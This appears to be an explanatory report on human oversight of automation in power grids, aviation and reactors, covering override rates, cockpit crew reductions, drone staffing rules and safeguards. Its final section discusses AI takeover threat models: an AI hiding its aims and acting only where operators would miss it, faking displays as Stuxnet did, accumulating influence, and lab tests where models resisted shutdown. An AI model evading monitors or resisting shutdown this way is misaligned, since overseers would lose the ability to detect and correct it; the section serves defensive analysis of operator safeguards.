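Ranking options influences an operator more than filtering them does, because it indicates what to do first. Suppose a tool offers three ways to relieve an overloaded line, all by changing the output of power stations. An operator who picks the second option has overruled the tool's first choice, but still may not have considered cutting off some customers, which the tool did not list. A yes-or-no prompt narrows the choice further. Making a preliminary decision first, as in the experiments Green mentions, could help, but operators may not have time in an emergency.

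The last step is default approval, in which the system acts unless someone objects. The A350's emergency descent works this way because a crew without oxygen may be unable to respond. In a control room, the same arrangement would treat a busy or distracted operator's silence as consent. A company might adopt it after finding that operators approved nearly everything anyway.

### How often do operators refuse?

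No published figures seem to show how often operators accept or override the AI tools described here. Khuhro reports how quickly Genie works, but not how often reviewers disagree with it or who is right when they do. Many companies may be unable to produce such figures. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

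Conventional grid software has left a better record of operators' decisions. For June 2026, PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) counts eight approved "shortage cases", dispatch solutions in which reserves fall below the required level. But this count is hard to interpret without the number of solutions operators rejected. The *2024 MISO SOM Appendix* (2025) by Potomac Economics, the market monitor for the grid operator in much of the Midwest and South, includes a section on software that recommends which generators to start. Market monitors could review AI recommendations in the same way.

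The collision avoidance system is advisory on most aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported on pilots' responses to it in radar data from the Boston area. Only about one response in eight was as prompt and strong as the system was designed for. In most cases pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in about a quarter they moved in the opposite direction.

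Those figures are evidence that people do not always follow machines. Some of the pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger. But moving in the opposite direction to the one instructed can cause a collision, because the system coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft.

An override rate is informative only alongside the tool's error rate. Operators who accept nearly everything from a very reliable tool may be doing an excellent job or may be barely looking. Airport security has a similar problem, so it occasionally inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether screeners notice. Planting false advice in a live control room would be too dangerous, but companies could do it on a simulator and publish how many of the errors their operators caught.

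## Does the requirement for a licensed person survive pressure on cost?

If operators accept nearly everything an automated system recommends, their employer will eventually ask whether it needs so many of them. Airlines have argued over this since the 1940s, and cockpit staffing is the longest record of what happens to a staffing rule when equipment improves and every crew member costs money.

### From five people to two

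Airliner cockpit crews grew before they shrank. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace the changes from 1931, when US rules required a copilot only on larger airliners and most airliners flew with one pilot. By the 1940s, a long ocean flight might carry five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Radio operators left when voice radio replaced Morse code. Navigators followed once inertial navigation systems could track an aircraft's position without star sightings.

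The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longer. In 1948, after a series of accidents, the Civil Aeronautics Board required an engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, although most manufacturers and airlines objected. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required the manufacturer to show that its proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely. Manufacturers could now eliminate the need for an engineer by automating the engineer's tasks, whereas they could do little about the weight of a large jet. The NRC made a similar change when Part 53 replaced fixed crew sizes with staffing plans for each plant.

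The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967, but airlines and unions kept fighting over whether to carry a third crew member. Federal arbitrators gave United's 737s a third crew member in 1970. A year later another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly the same aircraft with two, because the airline operated in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two. The dispute lasted until 1979, when a presidential board settled it in the company's favour.

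The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, writing that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. The task force's chronology shows that the FAA had approved a crew of two, so the third person was there because of labour agreements, not the aircraft's certification.

### The 1981 task force

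In August 1980 the FAA approved another two-pilot jet, the DC-9-80, and ALPA objected strongly. President Reagan appointed three experts to review the decision and advise on crews for the coming Boeing 757 and 767. They were John McLucas, who had run the FAA and the Air Force; Fred Drinkwater, who headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general. They had 120 days, during which they held ten days of public hearings and watched crews on dozens of flights.

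The unions argued that a third person added a margin of safety when workload rose unexpectedly, helped spot nearby aircraft, and could cover if a pilot fell ill. They also said the FAA had tested the DC-9-80 with test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the engineer's work, and that a third person with little to do could become a distraction. Both sides had some interest in the outcome, but McLucas and colleagues thought it was wrong to attribute the dispute to jobs or profits alone.

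Boeing's figures showed that two-person crews were safer, while ALPA's showed the opposite, partly because ALPA counted turboprops among the two-person aircraft. The task force went back to the original records of 230 accidents to US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
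|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which are weak evidence about the effect of crew size. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but their aircraft flew longer routes and so spent less of each flight hour taking off and landing, when most accidents happen.

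Other evidence was mixed. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, but the reports were voluntary and the analysts often had to guess the crew size. When three-person crews reported a near miss in which they had seen the other aircraft in time, the third person had seen it first in 37 per cent of cases. That is about the share expected if all three were equally likely to see it first, and it does not show how often the two pilots would have missed it.

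McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews. The data are too limited to establish this. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. Numbers this small are compatible with two-person crews having anywhere from half the crew-related accident rate of three-person crews to a rate nearly 40 per cent higher.

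The task force also relied on the workload tests, which it considered adequate for their time, and on its judgement that distractions should be kept out of the cockpit. It unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and said a third person would not be justified on safety grounds. It reached the same view of the 757 and 767 as designed, provided they passed certification. For later aircraft, it wanted the FAA to use airline pilots in its assessments, test combinations of failures and hire more software experts.

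Two-pilot crews then became the norm, even on the largest long-haul jets after the Boeing 747-400 entered service in 1989. Holbrook and colleagues' figures for 2007 to 2016 work out at about 1.6 accidents per million jet flights worldwide, below both of the task force's overall rates for American jets in the 1970s. The two counts define accidents somewhat differently, and engines, training and collision warnings improved in the meantime. The lower rate therefore does not prove that removing the engineer made flying safer, but it shows no sign of the harm the unions feared.

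Individual accidents provide evidence for both sides. In 1972 the three-person crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was dealing with a faulty indicator light, and nobody noticed that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude until the jet descended into the Florida Everglades. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and an off-duty instructor on board worked the throttles while the crew tried to reach Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

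### The case for one pilot in cruise

On very long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly during cruise while the other rests, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. EASA calls this "extended minimum-crew operations" and uses "single-pilot operations" for the more distant idea of having one pilot throughout the flight.

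Supporters of smaller crews point out that the autopilot already flies the cruise and the second pilot mostly monitors it. Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. An airline that could fly a route with two pilots instead of three would need a third fewer pilot hours on it. According to a report described by the Flight Safety Foundation, the motivation for smaller crews is often economic, either to reduce pilot costs or because airlines struggle to find and train enough pilots.

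The unions object first that cost is driving the proposal. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, says that putting economic gains first has tended to harm safety. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* adds that two people are needed to handle the workload and to protect against one becoming incapacitated. It also cites a poll in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted two pilots working together.

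A union white paper published by Cleared to Dream claims that 99.9994 per cent of the malfunctions pilots deal with end without an accident. This figure appears to be Holbrook and colleagues' estimate in another form, with the same weakness that most of the malfunctions counted are minor. It also doesn't show how many of the malfunctions one pilot could have handled alone.

Incapacitation is a better argument for keeping two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that is the risk per hour, and a long flight includes two solo periods of two hours each, an older pilot would collapse while alone about four times per million such flights. That is more than twice the overall accident rate for 2007 to 2016.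 The autopilot would normally keep flying, so most of these events should not end in a crash, but the aircraft has to detect nearly all of them and wake the other pilot.

### What EASA's researchers found

EASA commissioned the study from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, and several partners. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flights and equipment failures in an A350 simulator. They then went through the tasks of a two-pilot crew, from routine briefings to engine failures, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

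Pilots can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes on some flights, but manufacturers propose leaving one pilot alone at the controls for 120 to 150 minutes while the other rests. Research suggests that people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. On Air France 447, the captain returned from his break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, which was too late to prevent the crash.

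In the simulator, crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Several crews also had trouble working as a team again after the rest. In one session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned.

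The solo pilot would also have to stay strapped in, because turbulence can arrive without warning. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is about the length of a solo period. In one simulator study, pilots took about 90 seconds to detect that the person in the next seat was incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor system as reliable as a second pilot.

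EASA concludes on its website that, with current cockpits, "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that solo cruise is dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well some systems still in development would help a lone pilot, because the manufacturers had not shared the details, and a better cockpit could change the result.

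Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit from the proposal, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' flying hours stayed the same. Manufacturers would have to pay for new automation and airlines for new training. The proposal would save money only if regulators also let two pilots work longer flights.

In January 2025, EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). It now focuses on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, including systems that monitor the pilots' alertness. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, calls this a change of heart. ALPA warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

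EASA says experience with these systems on two-pilot flights could eventually support new ways of operating. Such experience would show whether an alertness monitor works, but not how well a pilot copes alone when it fails, because a second pilot would always have been there.

The United States has shown less interest in smaller crews. Aviation A2Z's *EASA Halts Single Pilot Ops Research Amid Safety and Tech Gaps* (2025) reports "limited interest" in them at the FAA. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included research on single-pilot cargo aircraft, but pilots' unions campaigned against the provision and Congress dropped it from the final law. There is no sign that Congress or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, moved to allow solo cruise in 2025 or 2026.

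### Drones without a licensed pilot

The FAA has gone much further with drones. Under its Part 107 rules, the person responsible for a small commercial drone must hold a remote pilot certificate and must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine for package delivery, crop spraying, surveying and similar work. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would fly no higher than 400 feet.

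The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two required positions for the larger operations. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and staff training, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The government would run background checks on both for security threats, but no federal examiner would test whether they could do the job.

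The FAA reasoned that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposed rules as a corporate responsibility model, in which the company, not individuals, has the duty to operate safely. Companies running higher-risk operations would need an operating certificate, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety. The proposal transfers responsibility from a certificated pilot to a company and the staff it designates. Part 53 gives the owner of a self-reliant reactor similar control over training and exams, but it still calls the people at the controls licensed.

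Some of the opposition came from the drone industry. DroneUp, a delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title. According to DLA Piper (2025), other companies complained that the proposal effectively rules out direct manual control, because coordinators would give high-level commands to an automated system. A coordinator who saw a drone heading for a crane could perhaps order it to stop or land, but not steer it away.

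Right of way caused the biggest dispute. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. A licensed pilot could then have to avoid an aircraft that no licensed pilot was flying. FLYING reported that ALPA and the main association of private pilots opposed the proposal. The official record, FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), lists 1,025,014 comments.

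The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026). The agency sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the text was not public, so the FAA may have changed the staffing provisions. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

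### Who asks, who blocks and what accidents change

| Proposal | Who wanted it | What they had to show | Who resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pilot jets | Manufacturers and airlines | That two people could handle the workload | Pilots' and engineers' unions | Allowed |
| One pilot in cruise | Airbus and Dassault | Safety equal to two pilots | Pilots' unions | No decision before 2030 |
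| Drones under Part 108 | Drone companies and Congress | That aircraft meet industry standards and companies can run them safely | Pilots' groups and some drone companies | Awaiting the final rule |

The burden of proof had a large effect on these results. In 1981 the task force allowed two-person crews because the evidence did not show a difference in safety between two and three people, whereas in 2025 EASA kept the two-pilot crew because the evidence did not show that one pilot was as safe as two.

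Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the current dispute. Suppose two-pilot jets have one fatal accident in 5 million flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that solo cruise is no worse, airlines would need about 15 million solo-cruise flights without a fatal accident, since

(1 − 1/5,000,000)^15,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

The 1981 task force could draw on more than 19 million departures with two-person crews only because the FAA had been approving aircraft for such crews since 1965. Regulators have to decide on solo cruise before any comparable record exists, so they depend on simulators and engineering analysis, much of which the applicants supply.

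Unions can delay a reduction in crew size even after the regulator has approved it, as they did with the 737, and they can lobby legislators. Where the crew size is written into law, the regulator cannot change it alone. *Single-pilot airline operations* gives the example of Britain, where legislation requires two pilots on large public transport aircraft.

Rules can tighten quickly after an accident. The 1981 task force recommended that copilots hold the same airline transport pilot certificate as captains, but Congress did not require this until 2010, after the Colgan crash, when it also added the 1,500-hour rule. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Within days EASA recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. The next year it let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to keep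 the practice, and German airlines dropped it in 2017. The American requirement may have lasted longer because it was in a statute, while EASA's was only a recommendation.

Long periods without accidents make the existing crew look larger than necessary, though that crew may be part of the reason there were no accidents.

### Erosion or updating

One could read this history as the slow erosion of a safety check. Cockpit crews shrank from five people to two, manufacturers now propose one for part of the flight, and the FAA wants to let drones fly with no certificated pilot. Reductions are also hard to reverse, and each smaller crew becomes the starting point for the next proposal. Once designers remove the engineer's panel, for example, an airline can't put an engineer back without rebuilding the cockpit.

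The other reading better fits the move from five crew members to two. Airlines removed radio operators, navigators and engineers, who each had a distinct job, after equipment had taken over their work. Accident rates did not rise, and ALPA itself eventually accepted two pilots after testing that it considered rigorous. The two-pilot minimum has lasted more than 40 years, although autopilots have improved greatly and airlines would have liked the savings.

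That history gives limited support for cutting the crew from two to one. The second pilot is there mainly to check the first and take over if necessary, and no machine yet does this as well. Going from three people to two left someone in that role, but solo cruise would leave it empty for hours at a time. It is therefore reasonable for EASA to demand proof before any change, though the proposal is certain to return because a smaller crew saves money.

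The proposed Part 108 is harder to judge. Nobody is on board a delivery drone, and a crash at low altitude would usually do far less harm than an airliner crash, so the FAA can reasonably accept less human skill. But the proposal drops the federal exam for flight coordinators, who would still have to notice when the automation was failing and intervene in time.

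## Would licensed operators be a check on an AI system acting against them?

Operators who monitor automation normally expect it to fail by accident. Some AI researchers worry that an AI system could instead pursue aims its users do not share and gain power they cannot take back. They call this an AI takeover, and they often cite the power grid as something such a system might come to control. Congress and the regulators wrote the licensing rules to address equipment faults and human error, so any protection the rules offer against a takeover is incidental.

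Unlike a broken sensor, an AI system acting against its operators could respond to how they monitor it. Suppose a crew would catch a fault in 95 of 100 equally likely situations. A random fault would then go unnoticed 5 per cent of the time. An AI system that was hiding its aims and could predict the crew's behaviour might act only in the other five situations, where the crew would always miss it. Licensing exams and simulator tests come closer to measuring a crew's average performance than its worst case.

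There seems to be no public record of an AI system working against the operators of a reactor, an airliner or a grid. The closest examples come from laboratory tests. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), some leading AI systems have resisted shutdown in some tests, though clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in one follow-up with three models.

### Why a takeover might still be hard

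A sceptic can accept that control rooms will depend on AI and still deny that this makes a takeover easier. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls one version of this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. According to this argument, an AI system could threaten humanity only after getting past several points at which people could stop it, the last being the decision to switch it off. The paper rejects the argument, but control rooms with licensed operators support it better than most workplaces do.

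Operators already have the legal authority to override automated controls, and they can often do so without relying on the AI system. In most American reactors, the manual trip cuts the electricity that holds up the control rods, so they fall into the core. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the controls. If a grid control room loses its computers, crews can drive to substations and operate the circuit breakers there.

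Licensed operators also work for many different organisations, with different equipment and procedures. Suppose an AI system's actions affected 20 control rooms, and each crew had a 20 per cent chance of noticing something wrong. If the crews noticed independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. But if all 20 relied on the same monitoring program, and that program hid the problem, the chance could stay near 80 per cent, as though there were only one crew. The protection therefore depends on how many independent sources of information the operators have, and it shrinks if companies all buy the same AI tool.

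A crew that notices a problem must also persuade other crews. In 2003, several organisations that could see part of the problem phoned FirstEnergy's operators, who discounted all the calls.

### Why nobody might have to seize anything

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports the opposing case. The institute is a non-profit that wants humanity to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control. The essay, by a single author, argues that people will willingly hand AI the grid and other vital systems because it makes them work better. The most capable system will get the most responsibility, so if one ever becomes dangerous, it will probably already be running important infrastructure.

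The essay compares two investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns more. Once everyone relies on the AI, giving it up becomes unacceptable. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, removing the AI would let 100 more patients die each week.

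MIRI also doubts that people would agree to a shutdown in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and people instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for one minute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly warns that shutting down AI built into power grids, communications and finance might be impossible without enormous disruption.

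These arguments are weaker for licensed operators than for society as a whole. A transmission company with a regional monopoly faces less competition than the investment firms do. A captain who disconnects the autopilot, or a reactor operator who trips the reactor, does not need a national consensus. Licensing gives the decision to stop to one person who is already there, which avoids much of the political problem that the Edison story illustrates.

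But operators will use that power only if they see something wrong at their own plant or on their own part of the grid. An AI system that helped choose thousands of maintenance dates, power purchases and software settings could gain influence through decisions that each looked sensible. Licensing protects least well against this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing influence in armed forces that cannot compete without AI, a loss like the one Kulveit and colleagues expect.

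Delegation alone is not a takeover, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence, so dependence or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this standard, operators who can still run the system by hand matter even if they rarely do so, because they give people a way to regain control.

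All of this is conjecture about systems more capable than today's. The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is also conjecture, about an AI that has run the economy for so long that it can fake everything human experts see on their screens. Stuxnet was a real attack, but on a much smaller scale.

### Two cyberattacks

Stuxnet was malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions. The earlier one interfered with the system that protected the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while sending the control room recorded readings from normal operation. The false readings would have deceived automatic alarms as well as people.

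The later version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed and did not replay recordings of normal sensor readings. Langner thinks staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. The software could not disguise the sound, but somebody had to be in the hall and suspicious enough to listen. The plant's centrifuges also broke down so often that failures looked routine, as the hot drain pipe did at Three Mile Island.

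A sample of the earlier version of Stuxnet reached a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but nobody recognised it until after researchers had found the later version in 2010. It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, because the centrifuges were unreliable anyway.

The attack on Ukraine's grid was much more obvious. On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They appear to have had access to the companies' networks for more than six months. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that the intruders locked operators out of their workstations. They also damaged equipment to slow the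 recovery.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. About two months later they were still running their networks with restrictions, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that relied mainly on interviews with staff. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a small share of customers. Manual recovery from a national blackout would be much harder.

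People carried out both attacks, so neither shows what an AI system would do, but they suggest which kind of attack trained staff can deal with. In Ukraine everyone knew something was wrong, and the companies had a way to work without their computers. At Natanz the staff had no clear reason to look for an attack. An AI system with hidden aims would be more like Stuxnet, with the added difficulty that the company would have installed it deliberately and come to trust it. But a company can limit what its own AI tool can do. A tool that can only read measurements cannot open a breaker, although it can still mislead the operator.

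### What no operator licence covers

A licensed operator can check only the decisions that reach them. On the grid, NERC requires certification for real-time control positions at three kinds of organisation: reliability coordinators, which oversee regions; transmission operators, which run the high-voltage network; and balancing authorities, which match supply and demand. The requirement does not cover staff at other companies or staff who prepare the next day's plans.

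Some of those people must be trained instead. In a 2014 petition, NERC proposed extending its training standard to staff at local transmission control centres who can act independently, and to support staff who coordinate outages or assess the next day's conditions. That standard is now in force, but companies design the training themselves and these staff don't have to pass a NERC exam.

Reactors and airlines have similar gaps. A licensed operator controls the machine, but other people, working under different rules or none, decide much of what the operator has to work with.

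| Activity | What it influences | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | What operators see and what the automation does | The company; also the NRC or FAA for some safety systems |
| Maintenance planning | Which equipment is out of service | The company; certificated mechanics approve work on aircraft |
| Demand and weather forecasting | How many power stations are ready to run | Grid companies |
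| Bidding in electricity markets | Which power stations run, and at what price | Power companies and traders, under FERC's market rules |
| Most local distribution | Supply to towns and neighbourhoods | The utility, usually under state regulation |
| Large data centres | Sudden changes in demand | The data centre's owner and operator |

AI tools already help with several of these activities, including outage planning at CAISO. A certified operator may later notice the effects of a bad plan, such as an overloaded line, and can still refuse to carry out the plan. But by then the power station that would have helped may be shut for repairs.

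Operators at American distribution utilities generally do not need a NERC certificate, even though the attackers in Ukraine struck regional distribution companies. There is a good reason for lighter rules, since one local network matters less than the high-voltage grid, but the same software may run many local networks.

Regulators have only begun to deal with data centres. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large reactors, after a fault on the grid. The grid's equipment had cleared the fault as expected, according to Meier (2026) in *NERC Computational Load Update*. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that it was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. Nothing suggests an AI system decided to do this.

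Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to file its first standards for such sites by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The August drafts that Meier summarises would require data centres to obey instructions from grid operators. Their staff would need initial training in handling spoken instructions, but the summary mentions no exam or certificate. The rules would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

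These rules would strengthen the authority that comes closest, among those any operator licence provides, to an off switch for AI. A certified grid operator can already cut off customers in an emergency, and the rules would give them a clearer right to order a data centre to reduce its demand. But this authority exists to protect the grid, and an operator who can see how much electricity a data centre is using has no way to tell what its computers are doing.

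### Safeguards that would give the licence force

Operators misled by an AI system would need instruments whose readings do not pass through the AI, a way to stop the machine that software cannot block, practice in working by hand, and permission to run without the AI. Regulators already require some of this, for reasons unrelated to AI takeover.

| Safeguard | Traditional reactors | Airliners | Grid |
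|---|---|---|---|
| Independent instruments | Largely required | Some required | Backup control functions required, but they may use the same software |
| Hardwired shutdown | Required | Autopilot disconnect required | No real equivalent |
| Practised manual operation | Required on a simulator | Required in training | Emergency drills required, but no practical exam |
| Authority to run without the AI | Operators may shut down; the owner decides the rest | The captain has it | Mostly up to the company |

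Reactors have the strongest protection. The NRC's design criteria for traditional plants require the protection system to be separate from the systems that normally control the plant, so that it still works if the control systems fail. Operators must be able to trip the reactor by hand through as little equipment as possible, and to shut it down from elsewhere in the plant if they have to abandon the control room. Where computers run the protection system, NRC policy since 1993 has called for displays and manual controls that do not depend on those computers.

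A hardwired reactor trip uses a switch and wires, with no software in between that could block the command. It stops the chain reaction but not the decay heat, so operators still need accurate readings of temperature and water level afterwards. Remote operation would weaken this safeguard, because a shutdown command from a distant control centre would have to travel over a communications link.

Airline jets must carry a third attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. It has to work independently of the other two and keep running for at least 30 minutes if the generators fail. Each pilot must also have a button that disconnects the autopilot. On many modern airliners, however, computers still translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces when the autopilot is off. The autopilot on Qantas Flight 72 was already off when the flight control computers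 pitched the aircraft down.

The grid has nothing comparable to a reactor trip, since disconnecting everything would cause the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. NERC requires companies to have backup control functions that do not depend on the main control centre, and to test them for at least two hours every year. This protects against a fire or the loss of a building, but less against a fault in software that both centres use, as FirstEnergy found when the stalled alarm program also disabled the backup server.

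Manual practice could more closely resemble a case in which an AI system acts against its operators. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to rehearse plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The licensing rules do not seem to require anything like this. Reactor operators practise with failed instruments, but they can usually detect the fault from other instruments on the same panel. An examiner could run a simulator session in which the main screens all show consistent but false readings, and record how long the crew takes to consult an independent gauge or phone someone in the field.

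Companies could also decide in advance what should make operators stop trusting the AI. For example, if an independent meter and the AI's display differed by more than a set amount, the operator would switch to manual control without asking a manager. With a fixed rule, operators would not have to justify distrusting a tool that is nearly always right.

Permission to switch off an AI is worth little if operators cannot run the system without it. Suppose a grid company keeps reserves equal to three times its typical forecasting error. An AI forecaster reduces that error from 500 to 300 megawatts, so the company cuts its reserves from 1,500 to 900. If operators then lost the forecaster, they would be 600 megawatts short of the old safety margin and might have to cut off customers when a forecast was far off. At a hypothetical price of $10 an hour for each megawatt on standby, keeping the extra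 600 megawatts would cost about $53 million a year.

Few companies would pay that much to guard against a takeover that may never happen. A smaller reserve, or contracts with factories that agree to use less electricity at short notice, would cost less and cover part of the gap. The spending is easier to justify because the same margin would help if the forecaster crashed, which is far more likely.
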